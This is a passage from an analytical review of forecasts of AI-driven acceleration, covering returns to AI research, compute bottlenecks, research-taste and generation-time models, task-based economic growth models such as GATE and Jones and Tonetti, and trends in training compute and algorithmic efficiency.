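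Their alternative calculation gives the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, and that these experiments need more computing power as the models grow. A company with ten times as many chips can then run no more of these experiments than before if its models have also grown tenfold. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

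If labour can replace chips, the condition for an explosion is still r above 1. If it can't, r doesn't matter, and software can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as a field advances. If β were negative, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used in training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the alternative version most, because it means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the data contain no variation in the input whose importance is in dispute. The baseline also depends on how computing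 prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu write that all their checks agreed with the main results, but a different price calculation lowered the baseline σ to 0.89, just on the side of complements.

The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Companies already use much smaller models to predict how a large one will perform, and automated researchers might get better at this. If experiments a thousandth of full size became informative, a company could run a thousand times as many, but compute would limit progress again once it had used up that gain. To escape the limit permanently, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the best models.

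Cunningham and colleagues consider the related problem that AI could invent excellent algorithms and still be limited by the computers it has, if those algorithms help only on bigger ones. They suggest that past algorithms may have favoured large scale because companies were buying so many chips and had little reason to look for alternatives. An AI company that couldn't get more chips would look for methods that work well on small training runs, as university laboratories do now. This is plausible, but nobody has shown how much such a search would find.

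### Data and the tasks that remain

Better algorithms and more chips may not help if a model has nothing new to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that outperforms them. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. AI research suits this method well, because a program can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. It is unclear how far such gains carry over to work that takes longer to check.

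Tasks that AI cannot do are a harder problem. They limit how much AI can speed up research, just as meetings and design decisions limit how much time an engineer saves when coding is automated. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until AI can improve another.

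In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train in the fastest time. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but after a few thousand dollars they achieved almost nothing more. Human contributors could continue at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. So far, then, adding AI labour isn't the same as adding researchers, although the simple version of the feedback loop assumes it is.

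The usual reply is that the list of tasks left to automate keeps getting shorter. In a theoretical paper cited by Chan and colleagues, Tom Davidson and three economists (2026) find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. There is no data on which research tasks will resist automation the longest, or on how much they will hold back the rest.

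### How strong is the loop today?

The Jones equation with L replaced by A describes a laboratory without human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still direct the work. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. For each of these links they define an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. AI progress accelerates on its own if the product of the three is greater than 1:

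(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Because these factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them can stop the feedback loop. A much better model doesn't speed up research if researchers get no more done with it than with the old one.

The return to research resembles r, except that research effort here includes chips as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate how capability responds to better algorithms from the relation between training computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training computation increases by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that the same proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

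The remaining link then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this is by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear speedup at that time. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a 4x uplift in a survey, which works out to 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. On this estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

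The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and coding is only part of research. The AI Futures Project cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of 1.7x uplift for AI research labour as a whole. Over the same 16 points, that would be about 3% per point. But a recent rise may not show in an average. If uplift took 12 points to reach 2x and only four more to reach 4x, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing.

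The threshold is just as uncertain. Some estimates have algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so even the 9% would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown much faster as a result, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what AI companies would have to disclose, above all how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

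### A model built on research taste

Most estimates of r assume that progress comes from having more researchers. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to turn such estimates into a forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the paper's forecast starts from trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a given level of performance, adds an allowance for gains in ability, and converts both into a number of parallel workers.

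The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit. If chips are scarce, a million researchers with poor judgement would mostly waste them. Its own model therefore emphasises *research taste*, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from the results. Researchers with better taste learn more from each experiment, so research can speed up even if the number of experiments stays the same.

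The model has three stages:

- **Coding.** The model forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for the help that AI already gives to research.
- **Research taste.** AI improves from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. Faster coding helps less and less during this stage, because the company runs short of chips for experiments.
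- **Full automation.** AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly it reaches superintelligence. The group defines this by a gap. A superintelligence is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The crucial question in the last stage is whether improvements in taste alone could sustain an acceleration, without more chips or better coding. This depends on how fast AI's taste improves, how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median researcher does, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, they could not in the median case, where each doubling of the speedup from AI would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulated runs, successive doublings became faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply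 as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

The model can also produce a fast takeoff without an explosion from taste alone, because it includes new chips and better coding. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland used his own judgement to raise these to 30% and 60%.

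These are informed opinions more than measurements. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. For example, the group based its estimate of how fast taste improves on how quickly AI has passed from weak to strong human performance on a variety of other measures, although taste may not follow the same pattern. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He wrote that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters, which is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 38% and, say, 50%.

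### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations so far assume that every small improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, many improvements don't speed up research until the company has trained a new model, which can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this delay changes what kind of explosion is possible. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the *generation time*.

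If every round of improvement takes six months, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite, however large the gains are. For efficiency to become infinite by some date, the rounds must shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers double the speed of computers and therefore work twice as fast on the next doubling. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds last one year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit and efficiency never becomes infinite.

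Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. His objection rules out literally infinite growth, but it is much weaker against an enormous acceleration, because growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time if returns are strong enough.

In the earlier example, with r = 1.5 and a pace that would double efficiency in 4.5 months, a thousandfold improvement took about 20 months. If the AI workforce instead improves only once every three months, when a new model is ready, and ideas keep getting harder to find in between, the same improvement takes about 28 months. The delay would give companies and governments more time to react, but the change would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

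The AI Futures Project found something similar when it added training runs to its model in August 2026. In earlier versions, better algorithms took effect without retraining. The group says the change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same update, Lifland made his assumptions about research taste more favourable to a fast takeoff, after seeing early results from a new evaluation by P-Zero Research. The group acknowledged that it might have missed other delays of this kind. Such omissions matter because a real laboratory has many more steps than the model, and most steps that modellers forget take time.

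A company can shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently to reach the same capability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both but consider it unclear how much either can help.

### From better software to the world outside

Suppose r is 1.9, chips are no obstacle and AI research becomes ten times as fast. In the equation, A, which measures efficiency, then grows ten times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. The company can run many more AI researchers on the same chips, but the model doesn't cover whether they could also design a better battery.

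Even the growth of intelligence is hard to put into such an equation, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A claim that AI's intelligence will grow faster than exponentially therefore depends on the choice of scale, and it isn't enough to predict which new tasks the AI will be able to do.

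The models that do forecast general ability also have to assume how research skill translates into general skill. The AI Futures Project describes its own conversion as very rough. Cunningham and colleagues allow that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms could speed up without the broad abilities that matter to the economy speeding up as much. This could easily happen if AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer.

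None of these models of the software loop includes obstacles to adoption, such as hospital approval, the need for new factory machines or opposition from voters. A high r is therefore compatible with the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, provided the resulting AI still has serious gaps in the real world. Rapid economic change is also possible with a low r. If Erdil is right that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, more chips and wider use could bring that about even if the software loop slows down.

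Outside events can also slow the feedback loop in AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research needs ever more computing power, such cancellations could limit its speed as much as any parameter in the equations.

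## Economic models of how capability becomes output

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30% every year. Economists call growth that fast *explosive growth*.

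In most of the models behind these numbers, an economy produces output by completing many tasks, and AI takes over some of them. The results depend on how many tasks AI takes over, how quickly, and how much the remaining tasks limit total output.

### Tasks that need one another

If a machine cooked unlimited meals for free, a restaurant could still sell only as many as its waiters could carry. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can replace chips, also measures how strongly tasks limit each other. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited.

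Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, one worker on each, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output Y then depends on the output y of each task:

1/Y = the average of 1/y over all tasks

At the start every task produces 1, so Y is 1. If AI then supplies 50 of the 100 tasks free and without limit, 1/y falls to zero for those tasks, and the average of 1/y across all tasks falls to a half. Output doubles, but it can't rise further however good AI becomes at those 50 tasks.

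This assumes that the 50 workers who used to do them stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has two workers and produces 2. The average of 1/y falls to a quarter, and output quadruples. If AI supplies 90% of the tasks, output rises tenfold when nobody moves and a hundredfold when everybody does. Other elasticities give very different answers, especially when few tasks remain:

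| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, nobody moves | Half free, everybody moves | 90% free, nobody moves | 90% free, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.7x | 2.7x | 27x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 4x | 10x | 100x |
| 0.6 | 2.8x | 5.7x | 32x | 316x |

Economists who expect modest growth argue that the tasks AI can't do put a ceiling on output. Even infinitely productive AI on half of all tasks may only double output, and the gain comes once. Spread over 20 years, a doubling means growth of about 3.5% a year. Economists who expect explosive growth point to how steeply output rises as the last tasks are automated. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move to the remaining tasks, output grows 25-fold as automation rises from 50% to 90% of tasks, and at 100% there is no ceiling. A hundredfold increase over 20 years means growth of 26% a year.

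The speed of automation also affects how easily workers can move into other jobs. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month. If AI took over most office work within a year, output would at first be closer to the figures that assume displaced workers stay idle. If it took several decades, people could retrain, and young people could choose other jobs.

### GATE: from computing power to output and back

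The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, combines this logic with estimates of how much computation AI needs to do human work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a loop:

1. Society invests in chips, chip factories and data centres, and in research that makes hardware and algorithms more efficient. This increases the supply of effective compute.
2. Models trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of tasks. Spending more computation when a model runs extends that share further and also provides more "digital workers".
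3. Digital workers join human workers, ordinary capital and natural resources to produce output.
4. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, and the loop begins again.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to give people the greatest benefit from consumption over time. Growth can explode because the economy can build digital workers, whereas doubling the number of human workers in a country takes a generation or more.

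With GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. GATE includes bottlenecks, but its default elasticity is about 0.6, the mildest case in the table above. At that elasticity, making 30% of tasks free would multiply output by about 2.4 if all the workers who did them moved to the remaining tasks. If this took five years, growth would be about 20% a year. GATE's result therefore requires very fast automation but no unusual economic assumptions.

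Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, also tested it with three obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and displaced workers never found other tasks. Simulated growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and became explosive around full automation.

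GATE's near-term figures are far too high. Its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely when they published it in June 2025. The model's planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, because the world's workers earn roughly $50 trillion a year and automating all their work sooner is therefore enormously valuable. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for research benefits they don't capture lowers the initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

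The growth in GATE depends on far more investment than people with their own money at stake have chosen to make. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but the gap is also evidence against the model. Investors may be short-sighted, or they may see obstacles that GATE leaves out, which Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

GATE's biggest omission is the barriers to using AI for tasks it can already do, such as regulatory approval for AI doctors, union resistance and customers who insist on a human. The model also assumes that enough computation can automate any task, including physical work such as bricklaying, without robots. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, adds that the model leaves out the availability of data and the new tasks that may appear as AI takes over old ones.

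Other omissions make GATE's modeled growth too slow. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and it can't produce a software explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI warns that the outputs aren't its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general dynamics. GATE shows what might happen if capability became output almost immediately, an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

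### When the hardest tasks set the pace

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they argue that AI that generates ideas could in principle make growth explode, but the sectors hardest to improve limit it. This is an example of *Baumol's cost disease*. As automation makes some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on everything else, so the slow sectors increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. In the paper's model, growth can still explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

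Charles Jones, who published the equation behind most models of the software loop, calls these hard tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even through electrification and the arrival of the computer. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

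Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this argument using an elasticity of 0.3. They first calculate how much GDP would rise if some tasks became free and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain would be a little under 20%. With an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP.

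They then simulate the future with a model in which automation helps researchers find new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In May 2026, in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gave a higher growth rate of 13% for this fast case.

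Whether AI can ever do the last few percent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom, is crucial in the long run. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But in the slower simulation, this limit on automation makes no visible difference for 75 years.

The historical evidence behind these simulations is shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. By that measure, machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth did not speed up over that period, which would be a powerful argument for slow change if the measure were reliable. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, however, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from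 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### Acemoglu's estimate and what followed

Acemoglu's low figure dates from 2024 and comes from a simpler calculation. He combined evidence on which tasks AI could affect with estimates of how much it would save on them. For example, if AI cut costs by a quarter on tasks that make up 4% of the economy, productivity would get a one-time rise of about 1%. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu's inputs implied less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, questioned some of those inputs and got 0.7 points a year.

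This method is sensible for a given generation of AI. It is of little use for AI that keeps learning to do more tasks or speeds up invention, and both estimates predate AI writing most of the code at a company such as Anthropic. More recent sceptics expect far larger effects, but still late. Jones thinks AI will change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's review argues in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that the effect on total growth will probably look modest for at least a decade or two, even if AI advances rapidly.

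### Which assumptions matter

Tasks are complements in both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, so the disagreement is about how strongly tasks limit each other and how quickly machines take them over.

| Model | Result | Assumptions that drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Under 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade | Limited savings on a limited set of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing the past | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | Elasticity of 0.3; machines improve as they have since 1950 |
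| Jones, fast case | 13% a year by 2040 | Elasticity of 0.3; all machines improve as fast as computers have |
| GATE with three obstacles | 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks | Weaker investment; displaced workers stay idle; no delay in adoption |
| GATE, default | Over 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks | Elasticity of about 0.6; enormous investment; no delay in adoption |

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas in reality, if free cooking made waiters the bottleneck, inventors would have a strong reason to work on serving robots. The model also can't represent AI research that speeds up AI in particular, or digital workers that companies can add by buying more chips. These are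 good objections, but nobody has yet shown how much such changes would raise the forecast. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to assume.

Complementary tasks can also encourage automation, because the tasks that limit output become the most valuable to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, presents a model in which the economy eventually becomes fully automated even though tasks are complementary. The result does not specify when this would happen.

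### Narrow and broad capabilities

GATE uses a single quantity, effective compute, to determine how many tasks AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues instead distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. An AI might be very good at speeding up a training program but poor at managing a building site.

In the software loop, only narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms, though broad capabilities also benefit from them. The loop can therefore speed up even if AI's broad capabilities don't improve.

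Whether the economy speeds up too depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to broad capabilities, and on whether that contribution shrinks. Suppose that by the time algorithms are ten times as efficient, their efficiency is growing 1.6 times as fast as at the start, but each 1% gain adds only half as much to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities, the part of AI progress that matters to the economy, then grow at 0.8 times their original rate, even though AI research has accelerated.

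An acceleration in AI capability could be narrow if broad abilities need data that better algorithms can't supply, such as records of what goes wrong on building sites. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still have some economic effects, such as from breakthroughs in computational chemistry, even if messier fields barely changed.

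The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing its test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could quickly make AI better at ordinary jobs. This is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects, and it would also remove the weakness Patel blames for slow adoption.

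### Revenue that buys more computing power

Economic output can also feed back into AI progress. More capable AI earns more money, which buys chips and data that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the software loop. Suppose progress accelerates when the combined strength of the loops is above 1. If software research contributed 0.7 and revenue 0.4, progress would accelerate, although neither loop could sustain the acceleration alone. A low return to software research therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

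The revenue loop can operate inside one company long before it shows up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues think this is obviously already happening. They cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still provide most of what the companies spend. Investors' expectations can therefore keep the loop going before customers pay enough to sustain it, and a loss of confidence could interrupt it even while the technology improves.

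The loop is slower than software research because a company has to sell its product and build data centres before the money produces better AI. The size of the economy also limits the loop. If AI spending started at 1% of world output and tripled every year while the economy grew by 3%, it would exceed world output in under five years. Well before then, either AI has to make the economy grow much faster or spending growth has to slow. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated how strong the loop is for the economy as a whole, and they found little direct evidence of how much a given gain in capability raises GDP.

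### Could physical production speed up too?

In a 2025 essay, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could also set off an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. At first AI would direct human workers, for instance by guiding an untrained person through each step of a repair. Robots would later replace those workers, and industry could then grow without more human workers.

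How fast a fully automated economy could grow depends on how quickly its machines can produce machines of equal value. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth two and a half years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. With robots doing all the work and capital as productive as it is now, the capital stock would grow by only 3% a year if owners reinvested 20% of output, and by 15% if they reinvested half. Growth of 30% would require them to reinvest almost nine tenths, or to build machines that produce much more relative to their cost. An industrial explosion is conceivable, because AI might design such machines and factories without workers could run all night, but replacing every worker with a robot would not be enough to cause one.

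An industrial explosion would also need robots good enough to do thousands of jobs. Self-driving cars alone took over two decades to develop, and many of those jobs are less standardised than driving.

Construction time rules out a physical transformation within months, but not one within a decade or two. Even if it took three years to build new factories and get them to produce their own equivalent, industry could grow by about 26% a year.

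Conversable Economist points out that output is also limited by land and natural resources, which AI can't create more of. The formula from the worked example shows roughly how much this matters. If inputs that now make up 5% of costs could never increase, while everything else became unlimited, output could still rise at most twentyfold with an elasticity of 0.5, which would take about 11 years at 30% growth. With an elasticity of 0.3, it could rise at most 3.6-fold, and explosive growth would end after about five years. Fixed resources therefore limit the size of an industrial explosion more than its initial speed.

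Most energy and materials are not fixed in this sense, since companies can build more power stations and open more mines. But they need permits, and they must either win the consent of people who live nearby or overcome their opposition. Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion of American data-centre projects cancelled over three years, even though the government wanted them built quickly. An industry that doubled every few years would need far more land and power than data centres do. It might grow first wherever a government was willing to override local objections.

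## Trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

The capability of the next AI models depends largely on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If computing power grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. If growth in computing power slows to 2x a year while efficiency still grows 3x, effective compute grows 6x a year.

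Algorithmic progress may also slow if computing power grows more slowly, because companies need chips to find and test better algorithms. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each took twice as long to double, efficiency would grow 1.7x a year and effective compute 3.5x. A thousandfold increase in effective compute, which takes 2.8 years at the original pace, would take 3.9 years if only computing power slowed and 5.6 years if both did.

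### Training runs, chips and power

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Companies used more chips, bought better ones and trained for longer. The cost of training has risen 3.5x a year. The evidence is thin after early 2025 because the leading companies rarely disclose how much computation their newest models needed. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations.

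Final training runs use a small part of an AI company's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and to training that did not directly produce a public model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock market listings revealed their spending. A company in OpenAI's position could therefore make its final run up to ten times larger without buying any chips, but only once, and it would have to give up the experiments that improve its algorithms.

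Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit of comparison, and that the world's stock had tripled during the year. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, because its data centres' power draw rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts and the chips improved. OpenAI and Anthropic together still had only about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

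### How long the growth can last

OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production.

Growth in AI chip production has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown 2.5x a year. If sales continue at that rate, the total stock of computing power will also eventually grow around 2.5x a year. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which only a handful of companies make.

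Money is the clearest limit on growth in computing power. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and it took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Their investment has been growing about 70% a year, while a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates increase computing power about 2.5x a year, in line with the chip sales. For computing power to grow 4x a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically.

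Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, 5x annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6x.

Power mostly limits how soon new capacity can open. The largest AI data centres now draw roughly a gigawatt, enough to supply about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. Even with funding, a large site has to be under construction by about the end of 2026 to open at the end of 2028. Local opposition has already stopped some projects.

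None of this would stop progress abruptly. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending, they would still add chips every year, and each new generation would be better than the last.

### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve through experiments, which require chips. This gives:

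growth of time horizon = γ · (growth of training compute + r · growth of experimental compute)

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training computation rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. As before, r is the return to research effort, but the effort now consists entirely of experimental computing power.

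If both kinds of computing power grow half as fast as before, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The two model families show slight signs of diminishing returns from additional computing power. If returns do diminish, the delays would be longer, and even AI that completes week-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

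These forecasts aren't evidence against a software-driven takeoff, because the model excludes one by assumption. In it, researchers contribute to algorithmic progress only through the experiments they run. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and also test a version in which researchers matter too. In that version, halving the growth of computing power reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the test uses the growth of OpenAI's human staff, about 1.6x a year, and a workforce of AI systems doing research could grow much faster.

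METR estimates that Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its earlier rate. According to a summary by Globaïa, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which is some evidence against a strict link between progress and computing power. But Anthropic may also have been running far more experiments, since Epoch AI cites a report that the company's total computing bill would double between the first and second quarters of 2026.

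The AI Futures Project also expects computing power to grow more slowly. When it lowered its projections for chips and staff in December 2025, its forecast for fully automated coding moved about a year later. But software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations, so scarce chips are more likely to delay a takeoff than prevent it. Kokotajlo has suggested that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because so many chips would have accumulated by then. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome a slowdown because it would give firms more time to adjust to imperfect AI, but the delays they describe would remain even if chips were plentiful.

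### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is easiest to measure for an old, small model such as OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019. By 2026, programmers could train a model that predicted text equally well in 1/700 of the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues, a gain of about 2.5x a year.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure for models as capable as today's, because nobody retrains them repeatedly as a public contest. Some researchers choose a level of capability and track the least computation any model has used to reach it. Others fit a statistical model to the release dates, training computation and test scores of many AI systems. Anson Ho reviewed both methods in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found error bars ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year.

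Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about 3x a year in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5x a year for all stages of training combined, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x. Ho's best guess for all stages is now 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he treats the figure as rough.

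The 3x figure is lower than the 10x figure partly because it leaves out later training stages, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. The data are also poor. Efficiency estimates depend on how much computation went into each model, and companies have disclosed little about this since 2024. Statistical studies often assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates up to nine times too high. Companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which can make efficiency appear to improve faster than it does in ordinary use.

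### Algorithms that need large computers

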